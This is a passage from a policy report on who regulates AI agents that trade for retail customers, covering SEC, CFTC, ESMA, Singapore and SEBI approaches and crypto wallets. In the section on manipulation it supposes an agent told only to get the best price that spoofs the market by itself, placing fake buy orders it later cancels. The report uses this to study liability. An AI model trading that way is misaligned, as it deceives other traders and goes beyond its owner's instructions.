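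Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee put this problem to Atkins on 23 June 2026, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026). Their 13 questions covered four main subjects:

- **The launch.** They asked whether the SEC had consulted the platforms and AI companies, and whether it had given any of them formal approval or guidance.
- **Safeguards.** They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended measures such as funding limits, order-size limits, approval procedures, transaction logs and a process for customer disputes.
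- **Responsibility.** They asked whether using a third-party agent reduces a broker's obligations, when an agent or its developer must register, and whether either must act in the user's best interest.
- **Risks and powers.** They asked whether the SEC had studied herding, false information and prompt injection, and whether it needs new powers from Congress.

The lawmakers requested written answers by 31 July. elmerdata.ai found no public reply by 13 August, and none seems to have appeared by early December. The letter has no legal force, and the lawmakers were in the minority party, so they could not compel an answer. Agencies sometimes reply to members of Congress privately, so the lack of a public answer doesn't show that the SEC has ignored the subject, but it leaves brokers and their customers without guidance on the central question.

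The SEC's later documents don't fill the gap. On 23 October, the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which include "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The announcement does not mention agents that trade for retail customers. In *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*, Hunter (2026) says the emphasis has moved from what firms say about their own AI to how they defend against attacks that use AI. Examination priorities create no duties, but examiners' findings can lead to enforcement.

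SEC examiners will also test brokers' recommendations of account types under Regulation Best Interest, which may matter more (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*). A broker that urges a particular customer to open an account for an agent might be making such a recommendation, even if it never recommends a trade. The rule would be harder to apply to an advertisement shown to everybody.

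The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures and other derivatives, is also still asking questions. It held a public forum on 28 October with a panel on whether its rules apply when agents transact for people, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that the chairman, Michael Selig, used the example of a refrigerator that earns rewards by locking up ether, and asked who is accountable for software that trades crypto for its users. He promised a "grounded" approach and invited industry comments, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. The forum created no new obligations for brokers or developers.

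### Europe, Singapore and India

In the EU, the binding law is MiFID II, the main directive on investment services. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued a public statement on firms' use of AI in services for retail customers. ESMA reminded firms that their management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them, and that they must still act in the customer's best interest. This guidance created no new duties.

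On 26 February, ESMA (2026) published a briefing on algorithmic trading, which it describes as non-binding, for the national authorities that supervise firms. It covers controls on orders before they reach the market, testing, governance and the outsourcing of trading systems, and has a section on AI. MiFID II's requirements for algorithmic trading apply to investment firms, so they don't cover a private customer with one agent. The briefing is therefore more useful for supervising a broker that runs agents than for deciding who must test an agent that a customer brings from elsewhere.

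The Monetary Authority of Singapore has published the most detailed design. Its paper of 3 July 2026 proposes SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), which places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), an action should go through only after the agent has declared it and the system has authorised and assessed it. The firm using the agent would also keep records for reviewing what went wrong and putting it right.

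For a retail order, the agent would declare that it wants to buy $50 of a share. The checkpoint would confirm that the customer's mandate allows the purchase, assess it, and release or stop the order. This is close to what a policy engine does, and it would turn many prompt instructions into hard limits. It would help less when the mandate is vague, because the checkpoint, like the agent, would have to interpret words such as "whenever". Singapore's regulator said that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what future guidance will require, so a firm can ignore it without breaking any rule.

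India has gone furthest in deciding who is responsible. In February 2025 its securities regulator, SEBI, issued a circular called *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* that binds brokers and exchanges. When an outside company's trading program reaches the market through a broker's connection, the broker is the principal and the company acts as its agent. The broker must monitor the connection for prohibited activity and handle customers' complaints about algorithmic trading, but it does not have to refund trades that merely lose money. The exchange gives algorithmic orders an identifier, and it can trace them and shut down a program that misbehaves.

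SEBI's rules fit language models less well. They distinguish programs whose logic the user can see and reproduce from "black box" programs. The provider of a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on each program and register the program again when its logic changes. A language-model agent seems to be a black box, but its logic may change whenever the customer rewrites a prompt or the developer updates the model. Customers who write their own programs must register them only above a threshold that the exchanges set at ten orders per second, and an agent that checks prices every five minutes would stay far below it. SEBI's approach therefore covers companies that sell agents through brokers better than it covers an agent that a customer sets up at home.

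### Manipulation without a manipulator

Much of US market-abuse law depends on a person's state of mind, which is a problem when no person chose the trade. The clearest case is spoofing, which US law defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Suppose an agent wants to sell crypto futures worth $1,000. It first places large buy orders at slightly lower prices, which makes demand look strong. Other traders raise their bids by 3%, and the agent sells for $1,030 and cancels its buy orders. Honest traders also often cancel orders as prices change, so intent separates spoofing from ordinary trading.

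If the owner told the agent to make demand look strong, the owner had the intent and used the agent to carry it out. If the owner wrote only "get the best price you can" and the agent faked demand on its own, the owner did not intend the deception and the developer knew nothing about the trade. The CFTC said in 2013 that spoofing requires more than recklessness, so carelessness in setting up the agent would not be enough to convict the owner. The vaguest instructions would therefore protect the owner most, as they would under the majority's test in *Quoine v B2C2*.

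Other rules cover part of this gap. The CFTC's general ban on deceptive schemes extends to reckless conduct, so an owner who kept the agent running after a warning from the exchange would be in a much worse position than one who didn't know what it was doing. Brokers can also face penalties for poor supervision even if they intended no manipulation. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell note that the CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their algorithms, but they doubt that this settles the matter for an agent that follows its own logic. In a December 2024 advisory letter, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing requirements apply to AI, but did not explain how to prove intent when software made the decision.

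EU law depends less on intent. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, placing orders that give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price can be market manipulation even if the trader did not mean to mislead anyone. A regulator could fine the owner in the spoofing example without proving intent. This closes the gap, but it may be harsh on a beginner who could not have predicted what the agent would do. A fairer rule might let regulators stop the trading and take back the $30 without proof of intent, and reserve heavier penalties for people who meant to deceive or who ignored warnings.

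Regulators would have even weaker grounds to act when many agents move a price together. The owners whose agents rushed to buy FEET did not need to agree on anything. Without an agreement or an intention to mislead, there may be no offence, although the people who buy at the peak lose just as much.

### New rules or old ones

The best argument for relying on existing law is that most of it covers what a firm does, whatever technology it uses. Debevoise describes how the SEC charged BlueCrest Capital, an investment firm, with failing to tell investors that an algorithm was managing much of their money and doing worse than its human traders. The SEC did not need a special rule on algorithms to bring that case. Detailed rules written for the agents of 2026 might also be obsolete within a year or two. Atkins points to the electronic trading systems of the 1990s, for which the SEC issued case-by-case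 guidance for several years before it wrote a rule. The small size of the average agentic account at Robinhood is another reason for some patience.

The case for new rules is that existing protections may not cover outside agents. The House Democrats note that brokers' disclaimers leave it unclear which protections still apply, and that a model may have no information about an investor's finances or tolerance for risk. They urged the SEC to return to the problems behind its 2023 proposed rule on conflicts of interest in technology that guides investors. The SEC withdrew that proposal in June 2025. elmerdata.ai warns that while regulators wait, companies' product teams and lawyers are deciding who is responsible, and their answer may become normal practice.

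Existing rules are probably good enough for an agent in a broker's own app, provided regulators say when its suggestions count as recommendations and when its trades count as the broker's decisions. They are not enough for outside agents, because a rule about recommendations has no effect if nobody has legally made one. Regulators could require any software that trades for a retail customer, whether or not it uses a language model, to stay within limits on orders and losses that the broker enforces, with cautious settings by default. This rule would still make sense if the technology changed, and the broker would not have to judge the agent's strategy. It would add some cost for brokers, and customers who trade heavily would find it annoying unless they could raise the limits.

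### Wallets with no firm behind them

These rules depend on a regulated firm that can apply them. An OpenClaw agent that holds a private key can trade on a blockchain without a broker or an exchange company, so nobody has a duty to check its orders, keep records or answer a complaint. The EU's regulation on crypto-assets, MiCA, covers companies that hold customers' crypto, give advice on it or manage portfolios of it, but its preamble excludes companies that only provide software or hardware for self-held wallets. Laws against fraud and manipulation still apply to the people involved, but authorities can enforce them only if they can find those people.

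US regulators are still working out where the boundary lies. Atkins notes that one blockchain program can execute a trade, manage the collateral and settle the transaction within seconds, although US law assigns those jobs to different kinds of firm. He wants the SEC to clarify how the definition of a broker applies to such software, which its staff partly addressed in an April 2026 statement on user interfaces. He also wants clearer treatment of "crypto vaults", programs that automatically invest users' assets. Congress did not pass crypto legislation before the November 2026 elections, and Selig was pressing ahead with CFTC rules without it, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

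Companies that check and sign an agent's transactions, as Circle does, are harder to classify than companies that only make software, because they could stop a payment. Regulators can also act where stolen money leaves the blockchain, since exchanges and stablecoin issuers can sometimes freeze it. But a freeze depends on someone reporting the theft quickly, and it does not help an owner whose agent made bad trades.
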